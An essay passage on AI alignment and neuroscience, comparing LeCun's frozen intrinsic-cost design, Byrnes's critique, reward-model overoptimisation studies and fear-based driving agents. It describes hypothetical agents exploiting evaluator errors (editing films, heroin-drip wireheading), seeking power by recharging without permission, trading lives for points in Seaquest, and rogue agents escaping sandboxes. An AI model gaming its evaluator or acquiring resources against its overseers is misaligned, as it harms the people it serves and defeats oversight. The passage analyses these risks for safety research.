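Biology is more relevant to what a fixed module can recognise. The inborn triggers in the rodent experiments were fairly simple, such as an odour that activates particular receptors. A robot can likewise measure heat with a thermometer. But LeCun also wants the intrinsic cost to register "joy in nearby humans", which no sensor measures.

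### Two problems of generalisation

Byrnes's objection in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is mainly about terms like this one. LeCun does not explain how to build them, so Byrnes suggests a method. The robot records video while it moves around at random. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain weighted negatively. The developers freeze this network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

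Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, while they deliriously thank it for continuing. The frozen network might give this scene the highest scores for interaction, company, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain. He does not claim that the robot would necessarily do this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind is pretty likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

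One problem is that the network learns from ordinary scenes but has to score scenes unlike any that people rated. Similarly, the critic learns from the intrinsic costs of past situations but has to judge plans unlike any the agent has tried. Solving one problem would not solve the other, since the critic could still badly misjudge a new plan even if the frozen network scored every scene correctly.

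Unfamiliar situations are more of a worry because the agent does not meet them only by chance. Its planner searches for whatever gets a low cost, and it cannot distinguish a good plan from a bad one that the evaluator has scored wrongly. In Byrnes's example, a robot that scores well by watching films of happy people starts to edit its own films. It finds that certain strange textures push the score higher because the frozen network scores them wrongly.

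LeCun's use of gradients might make such errors easier for the planner to find. Researchers often fool image classifiers by calculating which small changes to a picture would most change the output. The planner makes a similar calculation using the cost module, but it can change the module's input only by choosing different actions.

One possible remedy is to penalise plans that are too unfamiliar. Byrnes thinks this idea may have merit, but the simplest versions would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

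He also objects, for a different reason, to the terms that are easy to build. If the cost module penalizes a low battery, a plan that lets the robot recharge without anyone's permission scores better than one that depends on people who might refuse. Removing the battery term would not help much, since power and resources are useful for almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell. Curiosity creates a similar incentive, and the agent may not be able to learn without curiosity.

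These objections are strong against the design as LeCun describes it, but weaker against other designs he might have had in mind, because the rating scheme is, as Byrnes acknowledges, a guess. Byrnes also accepts that kind people exist, which is some evidence that a suitable cost function is possible. He adds that such a function might work only for a being with a human body who grows up among humans.

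### Reading the world model's variables

A reader of Byrnes's post replied that the intrinsic cost module would receive latent variables, the internal numbers that the agent uses to describe a scene, rather than raw video. LeCun's paper supports this, since the module's input is the state that the perception module estimates or the world model predicts. The texture trick might then fail, because the world model could represent the scene as a film rather than as real people.

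Byrnes agrees that this could help the frozen network generalise, but it would not help the critic. It would also make the ratings harder to collect. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which of these facts the agent's variables represent, and the raters would have to work that out from the numbers.

Another difficulty is that the variables change meaning as the world model learns. Suppose that when the developers freeze the module, a high value of one variable means that somebody is smiling. After more training, the same variable might respond to bared teeth, or to nothing in particular, but the module would still reward high values. The agent's behaviour could then drift even though its intrinsic cost never changed. LeCun fixed the module to prevent such drift. A mouse's reaction to fox odour avoids this problem because it relies on inborn wiring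 from the nose.

Another reader suggested that the world model's more abstract levels could learn so slowly that they hardly changed between versions of the system, perhaps for five years at a time. That would keep the variables stable, but the agent could form few new abstract concepts in the meantime. Developers could instead retrain the cost module whenever the variables changed, but it would then be a learned evaluator, subject to the kind of drift LeCun wanted to rule out.

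### What happens when systems optimise against a learned evaluator

Chatbots can be used to measure how much a search exploits an evaluator's mistakes. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a neural network called a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They use the reward model to improve the chatbot's answers, much as LeCun's planner would use a frozen network to improve its plans.

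Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimised too far against a learned reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

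In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores. Either way, the answers move away from those the original model would usually give. The researchers measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

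best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation pulls the score down. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β.

| Number of answers, n | Distance, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
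| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers produces a worse result than choosing from 1,400. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so the decline could not be detected from the proxy score alone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

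Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing movement away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

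A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, as measured by the gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

Random error is the simplest explanation for over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues point out that it cannot make the gold score fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus equally variable noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be about 1 point above average on the gold model, because half of its apparent advantage is luck. A higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, some of the proxy's errors must get worse as the search for higher proxy scores continues, which is closer to what Byrnes fears.

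Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. It measured success by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's answers.

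Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra preference data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached.

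This peak rose very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the curve continued, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held, though a little less closely, when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

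Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on the improvement from a simplified model, in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is larger than log(pM), more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation, so developers should increase K only in line with log(pM).

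These results support Byrnes's claim that optimisation can exploit a frozen evaluator's errors. They also show that an imperfect evaluator can be useful until the agent searches too hard. LeCun's difficulty is knowing how much search is too much. Gao and colleagues could tell when more optimisation began to make things worse because they had the gold score, but a robot in a kitchen would have only the proxy.

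The problem could be worse for LeCun's agent than in the experiments, because a planner could find much stranger options than best-of-n sampling, which only chooses among answers that an ordinary language model might write. It could also be milder, because a rule based on a thermometer has far fewer errors to exploit than a model of human preferences. Neither study measured a critic's errors, so they support Byrnes's point about the critic only by analogy.

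Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduces the damage. But they also cite a theoretical result from 2022 showing that, apart from trivial cases, optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless the proxy ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward does.

### Guardrails that have yet to be tested

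LeCun was still arguing for built-in objectives in August 2025, when he responded on LinkedIn to a call by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, for AI with nurturing instincts. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes LeCun calling Hinton's idea a simplified version of his "objective-driven AI". Such a system could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, "subject to guardrails". His main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy. He compared both to instincts and drives in animals. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he also wanted many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife.

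All of Byrnes's objections apply to submission and empathy, because somebody has to define both in code. The knife rule is easier to define, though the robot still has to recognise people and knives.

The 2022 formula adds the guardrails to all the other costs, although "subject to guardrails" suggests firm limits. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* similarly lists breaking a hard-coded constraint as one source of discomfort, alongside damage to the agent. When costs are added together, a large enough benefit can outweigh a guardrail. If swinging the knife near someone adds 50 to the cost but finishing dinner on time removes 60, the planner will swing the knife, whereas a firm limit would rule out that plan whatever the benefit.

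Even a firm limit would not cover the fast mode if the agent enforced it only during planning. The fast network would have learned from the planner's safe choices, but nothing would check its actions in situations the planner had never handled.

LeCun's paper reports no test of guardrails of this kind, and it is unclear whether any working system has tested them. He left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) describes systems that would predict the consequences of their actions and choose the best ones, with robotics and health care among the intended uses. That is the planning half of the 2022 design, and its success would not show whether the guardrails work.

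LeCun's most recent comments are about a different kind of protection. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview in which he discussed recent incidents of AI agents going rogue. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such agents. A better sandbox would limit what an agent can reach but would not change its objectives.

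## Driving agents trained with artificial fear

Several groups have built agents that learn to predict harm and avoid it. A programmer defines a disaster, such as a crash, and a network learns to recognise when one is coming. The researchers call the number the network outputs "fear", but their results don't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

### A model that predicts catastrophes

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a fault in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. These programs usually learn from a store of recent experience. Once an agent learns to avoid a cliff, its old falls drop out of the store. Further training can then erase what the network learned about the edge, and the agent falls again. A bigger penalty for falling does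 not help, because the penalty drops out of the store along with the falls.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, with records of its own. After each catastrophe, the program files the last few states as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both and learns the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. This is close to Byrnes's short-term predictor, except that the output changes the value of actions instead of triggering a reaction. The agent learns those values from a modified target:

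target = r + max Q(next) − λ × F(next)

Here r is the reward, max Q(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and F(next) is the predicted probability of catastrophe from there. The fear factor λ sets how much that probability counts. (The formula leaves out the discount factor.)

Suppose λ is 40. A step toward the cliff earns 0.9, with a best next value of 20 and a 30% chance of catastrophe, so its target is 0.9 + 20 − (40 × 0.3) = 8.9. A step away earns 0.7, with a best next value of 19 and no danger, so its target is 0.7 + 19 = 19.7. The agent therefore learns to step away.

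Subtracting fear could also make a good policy worse, so Lipton and colleagues calculated a limit on how much reward could be lost. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is perfect, and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time. The policy that is best with fear included then earns at most λε less per step, on average, than the best policy without it. If ε is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 when λ is 0.5, but the limit rises to 0.8, most of the available reward, when λ is 40. The guarantee is therefore useful only when λ is small or the best policy rarely enters dangerous states.

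A second theorem shows that the loss from errors in the fear model shrinks as the training data grow, assuming the data resemble the situations the trained agent will meet. An appendix adds a further term because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

In the simplest experiment, an agent on a hill earned more reward the higher it stood, but died if it walked off the end. Ordinary Q-networks kept dying periodically, while every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, agents with a short fear radius sometimes failed. In the failed runs, fear rose only five moves before the pole fell, too late to prevent the fall.

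Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored, while the fearful one learned to cross. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored more and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it scored more but died about as often as the ordinary agent. The researchers suspect it found a way to trade lives for points. If so, a large enough benefit could outweigh the fear penalty, just as it can outweigh the guardrails in LeCun's formula.

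### FNI-RL and its adversary

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes FNI-RL, a method that trains driving agents with artificial fear modeled on the amygdala. According to NTU (2024), the Singapore university where the team worked, the fear signal combines anticipated harm with uncertainty.

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how FNI-RL uses the fear signal. A protagonist agent learns to maximize reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and an adversary agent learns to maximize that fear. At each step the program combines the two agents' preferences to choose the car's action. The adversary presumably gives the protagonist practice with dangers that a careful driver would rarely meet.

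Rong and colleagues object that FNI-RL calculates fear from the current state alone, so two similar scenes produce similar fear even if another driver in one of them is about to turn across the car's path. This criticism warrants some caution because they were promoting a rival system and their description is hard to reconcile with NTU's mention of anticipated harm.

He and colleagues report that their agent outperformed other programs and drove about as well as 30 certified human drivers in various dangerous situations. NTU also says the agent was better than people at avoiding collisions when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane.

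### Brain-SAD's two policies

Brain-SAD, the system that Rong and colleagues built, predicts the traffic before it calculates fear. It starts from the relative distance, direction, speed and heading of each nearby vehicle. Several neural networks then simulate the next few steps, and each predicts the new state, how uncertain that prediction is, and the chance of a collision. The fear signal is a weighted average over these imagined futures:

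fear = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

If β is 0.7, the average collision risk is 0.4 and the average uncertainty is 0.2, fear is 0.34.

Fear raises a running signal that Rong and colleagues call nervousness, and the absence of fear raises another called calmness. Each signal retains part of its previous value, so a single moment of fear doesn't necessarily change the car's behaviour. A long-term policy drives the car when calmness exceeds nervousness. Otherwise, a short-term policy takes over to prevent a crash.

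The long-term policy considers several actions and estimates each one's future reward and fear cost. The fear cost combines the fear signal with a learned estimate of later costs. The program looks for the mix of actions with the highest expected reward, provided that the expected fear cost stays below a limit and the policy does not change too much in one update. The solution is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^((reward − λ × fear cost) / η)

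Suppose λ and η are both 1. Entering a junction has a reward of 5 and a fear cost of 3, while waiting has a reward of 4 and a fear cost of 1. If the two actions were equally likely before, the car now waits with 73% probability. Without the fear costs, it would enter with 73% probability.

The short-term policy relies on a formula from elementary physics. For each nearby vehicle that is closing in and could hit the car soon, the program calculates how hard the car must brake:

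required braking = closing speed² / (2 × (distance − minimum distance))

If another vehicle is 22 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, the agent's car must brake at 2.5 m/s² to stay at least 2 metres from it. At 12 metres, it must brake at 5 m/s². The program takes the largest braking requirement among nearby vehicles and picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Rong and colleagues call this limit a "dynamic fear boundary", but the formula does not include the fear signal, which only helps to decide when the short-term policy takes control.

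### Results at simulated junctions

Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at junctions without traffic lights. They compared it with 14 other methods, including FNI-RL, planners that predict future traffic, and three systems based on language models. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended without a collision.

| Driving task | Brain-SAD | FNI-RL | Best other method |
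|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, with one car turning suddenly | 97.6% | 96.7% | 97.3% (Iso-Dream++) |
| Straight across heavier traffic, with two cars turning suddenly | 97.1% | 93.5% | 96.7% (SafeAuto) |
| Six junctions in a row | 94.0% | 92.2% | 88.9% (SVPG) |

Brain-SAD did best on every task, but some of its leads are very small. Each single-junction result averages three rounds of 150 episodes, so Brain-SAD's lead over SafeAuto is about two episodes in 450. The six-junction test compared it with only three other methods. Rong and colleagues also had to reproduce the competing methods and adapt them to SUMO, which may have put some at a disadvantage. They seem to have calculated the rates from training episodes, so the figures mix early mistakes with later, better driving.

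Brain-SAD's gains in speed are clearer. It crossed the heavier traffic in 28.1 seconds on average, compared with 30.9 for FNI-RL and 31.6 for SafeAuto. It also drove closer to other vehicles than most methods. In the test with one sudden turn, its median time to collision was 1.0 second, compared with 1.7 for the most cautious method. Rong and colleagues call this "somewhat aggressive" but acceptable. Even an agent built around fear could drive this close if its fear only has to stay below a limit, because it then gains nothing by leaving a wider margin.

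### Which components mattered

Rong and colleagues removed parts of Brain-SAD and measured the success rate on two tasks.

| Version | Left turn | Straight across, one sudden turn |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Both policies, but no imagined futures | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Long-term policy only | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Long-term policy only, without the fear cost | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| Short-term policy only | 95.3% | 93.3% |
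| Short-term policy only, without the braking requirement | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Short-term policy only, without the braking requirement or action limits | 86.7% | 82.0% |

The fear cost helped the long-term policy, especially on the second task. But the largest drop in performance came from removing fixed, hand-coded limits on steering and acceleration, which have little to do with fear. On the second task, adding the short-term policy to the long-term one prevented about one failure in 450 episodes. It mainly made trips faster, cutting the average from 29.8 seconds to 22.3.

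Neither half of the fear signal was consistently better. Using only collision risk gave success rates of 98.4% and 96.7%, while using only uncertainty gave 96.2% and 97.3%. In another set of control experiments, *Learning from World Feedback* found that penalising uncertain predictions raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Replacing that penalty with measured distances, time to collision and a model trained on past collisions cut the rate to between 1% and 14%. The model trained on past collisions is much like Lipton and colleagues' fear model.

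Part of the trouble may be how Brain-SAD measures uncertainty. It averages the spread that each network predicts, but networks that have never seen a situation can all predict a small spread and still be wrong. The amount of disagreement between the networks' predictions would be a better sign that a situation is unfamiliar, but the formula leaves it out.

### Handing control to an expert

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula for fear in SAGE, described in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. When fear passes a threshold, SAGE hands control to an expert, which may be a person, a set of rules or a separately trained program. The agent then learns from what the expert did.

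The threshold depends on "curiosity", which is the error in the agent's latest prediction of the next state:

threshold = maximum − ρ × (maximum − minimum)

ρ is the curiosity signal on a scale from 0 to 1. If the threshold can vary between 0.3 and 0.8, a fear of 0.5 leaves the agent in control on a familiar road, where ρ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7. On a strange one, where ρ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.35, the same fear brings in the expert. Despite its name, curiosity here makes the agent more cautious.

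SAGE also deals with the problem that appeared in Seaquest. It treats a crash as the end of the episode and penalizes it enough that, under certain assumptions, a route that ends in a crash can't be worth more than a safe one. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulations, recorded traffic scenarios and tests with a real mobile robot, while the system performed its tasks about as well as strong existing policies.

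### Whether the programs resemble an amygdala

All of these systems combine fixed rules with learned predictions.

| System | What programmers fixed | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues' agents | Which states are catastrophes, the fear radius and the fear factor | The probability of catastrophe and the value of each action |
| FNI-RL | Which events count as harm and the limit on total fear | The protagonist's and adversary's policies |
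| Brain-SAD | What counts as a collision, the limits on fear cost and actions, the danger thresholds and the braking formula | Traffic and collision predictions, reward and cost estimates, how fast nervousness and calmness change, and both policies |
| SAGE | What counts as a safety violation, the crash penalty and the range of the threshold | Traffic and risk predictions and the driving policy |

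Biology broadly supports this arrangement. In the simulator, a collision supplies the label that trains a network to recognise dangerous traffic, much as a shock trains the amygdala to respond to a tone. But many programs that learn to predict a bad event could be compared to the amygdala in this way, and Lipton and colleagues built theirs without modelling the amygdala.

Brain-SAD's more specific parallels with the brain are weaker. Rong and colleagues describe the amygdala as releasing norepinephrine for nervousness and serotonin for calmness. In standard anatomy, cells in the brainstem make these chemicals and supply them to the amygdala. Brain-SAD also assigns emergency braking to a pathway through the basal ganglia, although a hardwired rule for avoiding a crash is closer to what Byrnes places in the brainstem. The program doesn't distinguish between the basolateral, central, medial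 and cortical parts of the amygdala.

He and colleagues say their results shed light on the "crucial role of simulating the amygdala function". To show that, they would have to compare their agent with one that had the same information and training but a less amygdala-like design. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a system that uses game theory, predicts traffic and limits risk outperformed human drivers and other programs. The amygdala inspired the agents trained with artificial fear, but their success is not evidence about how it works.

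### What a collision signal leaves out

Brain-SAD has driven only on simulated roads, where the program can read the position and speed of every nearby car directly. A real car has to estimate them from its sensors. SAGE has been tested outside simulation, but on a small robot, which is very different from a car in traffic.

Collisions are also unusually easy to define. Lipton and colleagues assume only that the program can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. This is easy when a simulator reports every crash, but much harder when the harm is distress or a loss of freedom. A fear model trained on the wrong labels would predict the wrong thing, however accurately it predicted those labels.

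None of these experiments tested whether a fear signal could represent human welfare. The closest measure in Brain-SAD's results, "Comfortable", records how steady the car's speed is from one step to the next, so a car could score perfectly even if its passenger were terrified. The researchers also did not check whether the fear model's errors grew as the agent optimised harder against it, which is how Gao and colleagues detected over-optimisation in chatbots.

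## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for design

The driving agents rely on a simulator to report every crash. Animals don't have anything like this, and a household robot wouldn't either, but all three need some fixed parts to learn from. The table compares the four groups of animal experiments with the three AI designs.

| Case | What is fixed | What is learned | Where the teaching signal starts | When the learned estimate counts |
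|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and shock | Freezing and the response to pain | Which cues predict a shock | The PAG and the parabrachial nucleus | As soon as the tone sounds |
| Changing rewards | Reactions to juice and air puffs | The value of pictures and of sides | Midbrain dopamine cells for the surprise signal, unknown for the value signals | More if it rated the last choice highly, in Woo and colleagues' model |
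| Robot predator | Flight from a large approaching object, at least in part | Which pellets are safe to take | Perhaps the dorsal PAG | When the rat comes back out for the nearer pellet |
| Odours and mates | Avoidance of fox odour, and some cells' preference for males | New meanings for odours, and faster responses to males | The inborn reactions need none | More when certain central amygdala cells are active |
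| Byrnes's proposal | The hypothalamus and brainstem | The Thought Assessors and the cortex | The hypothalamus and brainstem | Unless a hardwired circuit has better evidence |
| LeCun's proposal | The intrinsic cost | The critic and the world model | Recorded intrinsic costs | In every plan, added to the intrinsic cost |
| Driving agents | What counts as a crash, and limits on fear or braking | Danger predictions and the driving policy | Crashes in the simulator | In Brain-SAD and SAGE, until danger brings in an emergency policy or an expert |

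Wherever researchers have traced a teaching signal, it starts outside the part that learns, usually with something simple such as a shock or a crash. The signal LeCun proposes, based on the joy of nearby humans, would be less simple.

Some of this similarity comes from the way the table divides each system into fixed and learned parts. Any system that learns has something fixed, if only its learning rule, so finding both parts in a brain and a driving program is weak evidence that the two work alike. The last column is more informative because the cases differ in what happens when the two parts conflict. LeCun's agent adds the two scores, while Byrnes's hardwired circuits can override the learned estimate entirely.

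### What it costs to learn from harm

An invented example shows why a designer might want both kinds of evaluator. Suppose a robot has 200 encounters, 20 harmful and 180 safe. It loses 50 points for each harm it fails to avoid and 1 point for each false alarm.

A fixed evaluator detects 70% of the harms and raises a false alarm in 20% of the safe encounters. Its six missed harms carry a total penalty of 300, and its 36 false alarms add 36, for a total of 336.

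A learned evaluator starts untrained and raises no alarms until four harms have occurred, for a loss of 200. From then on, it detects 95% of harms and raises false alarms in 5% of safe encounters. If the safe encounters are spread evenly, 36 come before the evaluator is trained and 144 after. The remaining 16 harmful encounters add an average loss of 40 in total, and the false alarms add about 7, bringing the total loss to about 247.

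The robot could also use the fixed evaluator until the learned one is ready.

| Evaluator | Cost during the first four harmful encounters | Cost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only | 67 | 269 | 336 |
| Learned only | 200 | 47 | 247 |
| Fixed first, then learned | 67 | 47 | 114 |

The combination performs best in both periods. Which of the other two does better depends on how long the robot operates. The learned evaluator begins to outperform the fixed one overall only at the 14th harmful encounter, so a robot or an animal with a short life would do better with the fixed one. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes recommends hardwired reactions for things that matter from birth or that would be fatal to get wrong even once. The example leaves out fatal harms, which would destroy the learner before it could benefit from what it had learned.

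The figure of 114 also assumes that the learner learns from the fixed alarm, even when the robot escapes unharmed. If it learned only from real harm, a good alarm would slow its learning. The fixed evaluator misses three in ten harmful encounters, so the robot would need about 13 of them to be harmed four times. The total would then be about 244, hardly better than with the learned evaluator alone.

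But the alarm is an unreliable training signal. About seven of the roughly ten alarms in the first period are false, so a learner that copied the alarm exactly would copy its mistakes and never reach 95% accuracy. The learner needs other evidence about which alarms were justified, and a robot that always flees can't get it, because it never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed.

Byrnes's hardwired circuits provide a partial remedy by cancelling an alarm that has lasted a long time without anything happening. This works for a boy standing on a ladder, but not for an animal that has already left.

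### If the amygdala is a learned critic

A learned critic can't make useful evaluations before it is trained, so copying its structure into a machine would provide a way to learn but no fears or desires. Designers should therefore focus on the fixed signals that train the critic and the experience it learns from.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's model, makes this case for AI research in general. It divides the subject into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third. As evidence that much of the brain's inborn complexity is in its training signals, it cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The finding fits that claim, but those regions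 also regulate the body, which might require many cell types anyway.

The essay also explains why the ultimate goal makes a poor training signal. An animal that learned only from whether it survived would get its first negative signal when it died, too late to learn from it. Evolution instead gave animals intermediate rewards, such as the pleasures of warmth, food and play. Similarly, a designer who wants to prevent a disaster needs signals that come well before it.

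Simple signals can be enough to learn complex concepts if the learner has the right experience. Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant begins with a detector for one object setting another in motion. Whatever causes the motion is probably a hand, so the detector's output can serve as a label for learning to recognise hands. An inborn face detector draws attention to the eyes, and because people tend to look toward hands, the infant can then learn to tell where someone is looking without a programmed definition of gaze. But in a room full of moving machinery, the infant would learn something quite different from the same motion detector.

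Byrnes notes in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* that a brain-like AI's source code would have a slot for a reward function, which its programmers would have to fill. He disagrees here with Jeff Hawkins (*A Thousand Brains*), who has a similar two-part picture of the brain. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which he admits is a little unkind, Hawkins considers a cortex harmless because it has no goals of its own, like a map. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to stop at the cortex. A working machine will also need a steering part, and its safety will depend on how people build that part. I think Byrnes is right, and his point holds even if he is wrong about which parts of the brain do the steering.

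### If the amygdala has inborn triggers

Inborn triggers such as fox odour would be a precedent for putting fixed content into an evaluator, as LeCun proposes, but only for cues that a simple circuit can recognise. Nothing in the animal experiments suggests that a hardwired circuit could recognise joy, consent or a fair bargain.

The location of those triggers in the brain matters less to an engineer. A midbrain circuit that detects the approaching bird would be as good a precedent for a hand-written danger rule as an amygdala cell. The location becomes important only if it shows that fixed and learned content can share a circuit.

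### If the amygdala is mixed

If some brain regions are fixed and others are learned, that would support a machine with separate fixed and learned modules, whereas a single circuit that is partly fixed and partly learned would support a network that starts with preset weights and continues to learn.

In the cost example, a single network that started with the fixed evaluator's accuracy and improved to the learned evaluator's would also cost 114, with one module instead of two. But training would change its preset weights, leaving no fixed alarm to fall back on. In the comments on *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor*, Byrnes makes the related point that a reaction needs a sensory route that does not learn if its trigger must stay the same throughout life.

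He prefers the idea of separate pathways to the popular idea of "evolution as pretraining", in which genes set the initial state of a single pathway and experience then modifies it. He cites a 2010 study by Ha and colleagues that found one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses in the worm *C. elegans*. He adds that he is no expert on the worm and does not know how much its learning pathway starts from scratch.

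The medial amygdala's Foxp2 cells kept their preference for males as their responses improved with experience, which is modest evidence that learning need not erase preset reactions. A designer could aim for the same result by letting training adjust how strong a preset response is but not what triggers it.

### What engineers can do that genes cannot

Programmers who write all their code before training cannot refer to a learned idea, and neither can genes. But programmers could train a network first, find the internal states that correspond to the idea, and attach a rule to them. They can then freeze the network so that those states keep their meaning.

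Byrnes suggests something close to this in *Two subsystems*. He writes that a drive to pay attention to human language would need only a classifier that can tell with reasonable accuracy whether a sound is speech, which he considers trivial with current tools. The classifier would be a trained network inside the supposedly hardwired part of the machine. A fixed evaluator in a machine can therefore recognise much more than an inborn circuit can, though it may still misjudge unfamiliar scenes, and a planner may exploit its errors.

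Machines can also avoid some of the harm involved in learning. If the robot in the example suffered its first four harms in a simulator, the learned evaluator would be ready before the first real encounter, and the total cost of all 200 encounters would be only 59, lower than with the combination of fixed and learned evaluators. One robot could also pass its trained network to the next, whereas a rat cannot pass a trained amygdala to its offspring. So one of the main reasons for an animal to have inborn triggers may not apply to a machine, at least where simulated harm resembles real harm, which is much more likely for crashes than for distress.

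Copying the brain faithfully would also copy its faults. An exact copy of a human amygdala, for example, could presumably develop phobias. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They recommend copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate.

Two of the proposals that Mineault and colleagues review bear directly on evaluators. One is to work out the brain's reward and loss functions (the scores that its learning improves) from behaviour, trained networks and comparisons between species, and the other is to examine the inside of AI systems with methods from neuroscience. They describe many of the proposals in this field as embryonic and warn that some attempts to copy neural systems could increase the risks, so a design based on an accurate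 account of the amygdala would not automatically be safe.

A more basic doubt is whether future AI will resemble a brain at all. Byrnes expects that today's language models will not lead to general intelligence and that researchers will eventually build something more brain-like, which learns continuously. Asterisk points out that many AI researchers disagree, and that if they are right, his model has little to offer AI safety. Even a complete understanding of how the brain steers itself might not help anyone steer a machine far more intelligent than a person. Biology can suggest designs and show that they work in animals, but engineers still have to test them in machines.

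### One value or many predictors

An agent choosing between charging its battery and helping someone must compare the two on a common scale. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes says a value function is essential for such choices, whether a person is deciding between television and the gym or a worm between digging and swimming.

A single number also discards information. An agent that stores only "bad" cannot tell whether to expect pain, a reprimand or a flat battery, so it cannot adjust, as the rats in the salt experiment did, when one of these stops mattering. With many separate predictors, as Byrnes proposes, developers could also see which prediction led to a decision.

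Fruit flies offer some support for many separate teaching signals. According to Asterisk, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, each sending signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. The drawback for a designer is that every predictor needs its own teaching signal, and each signal could be wrong.

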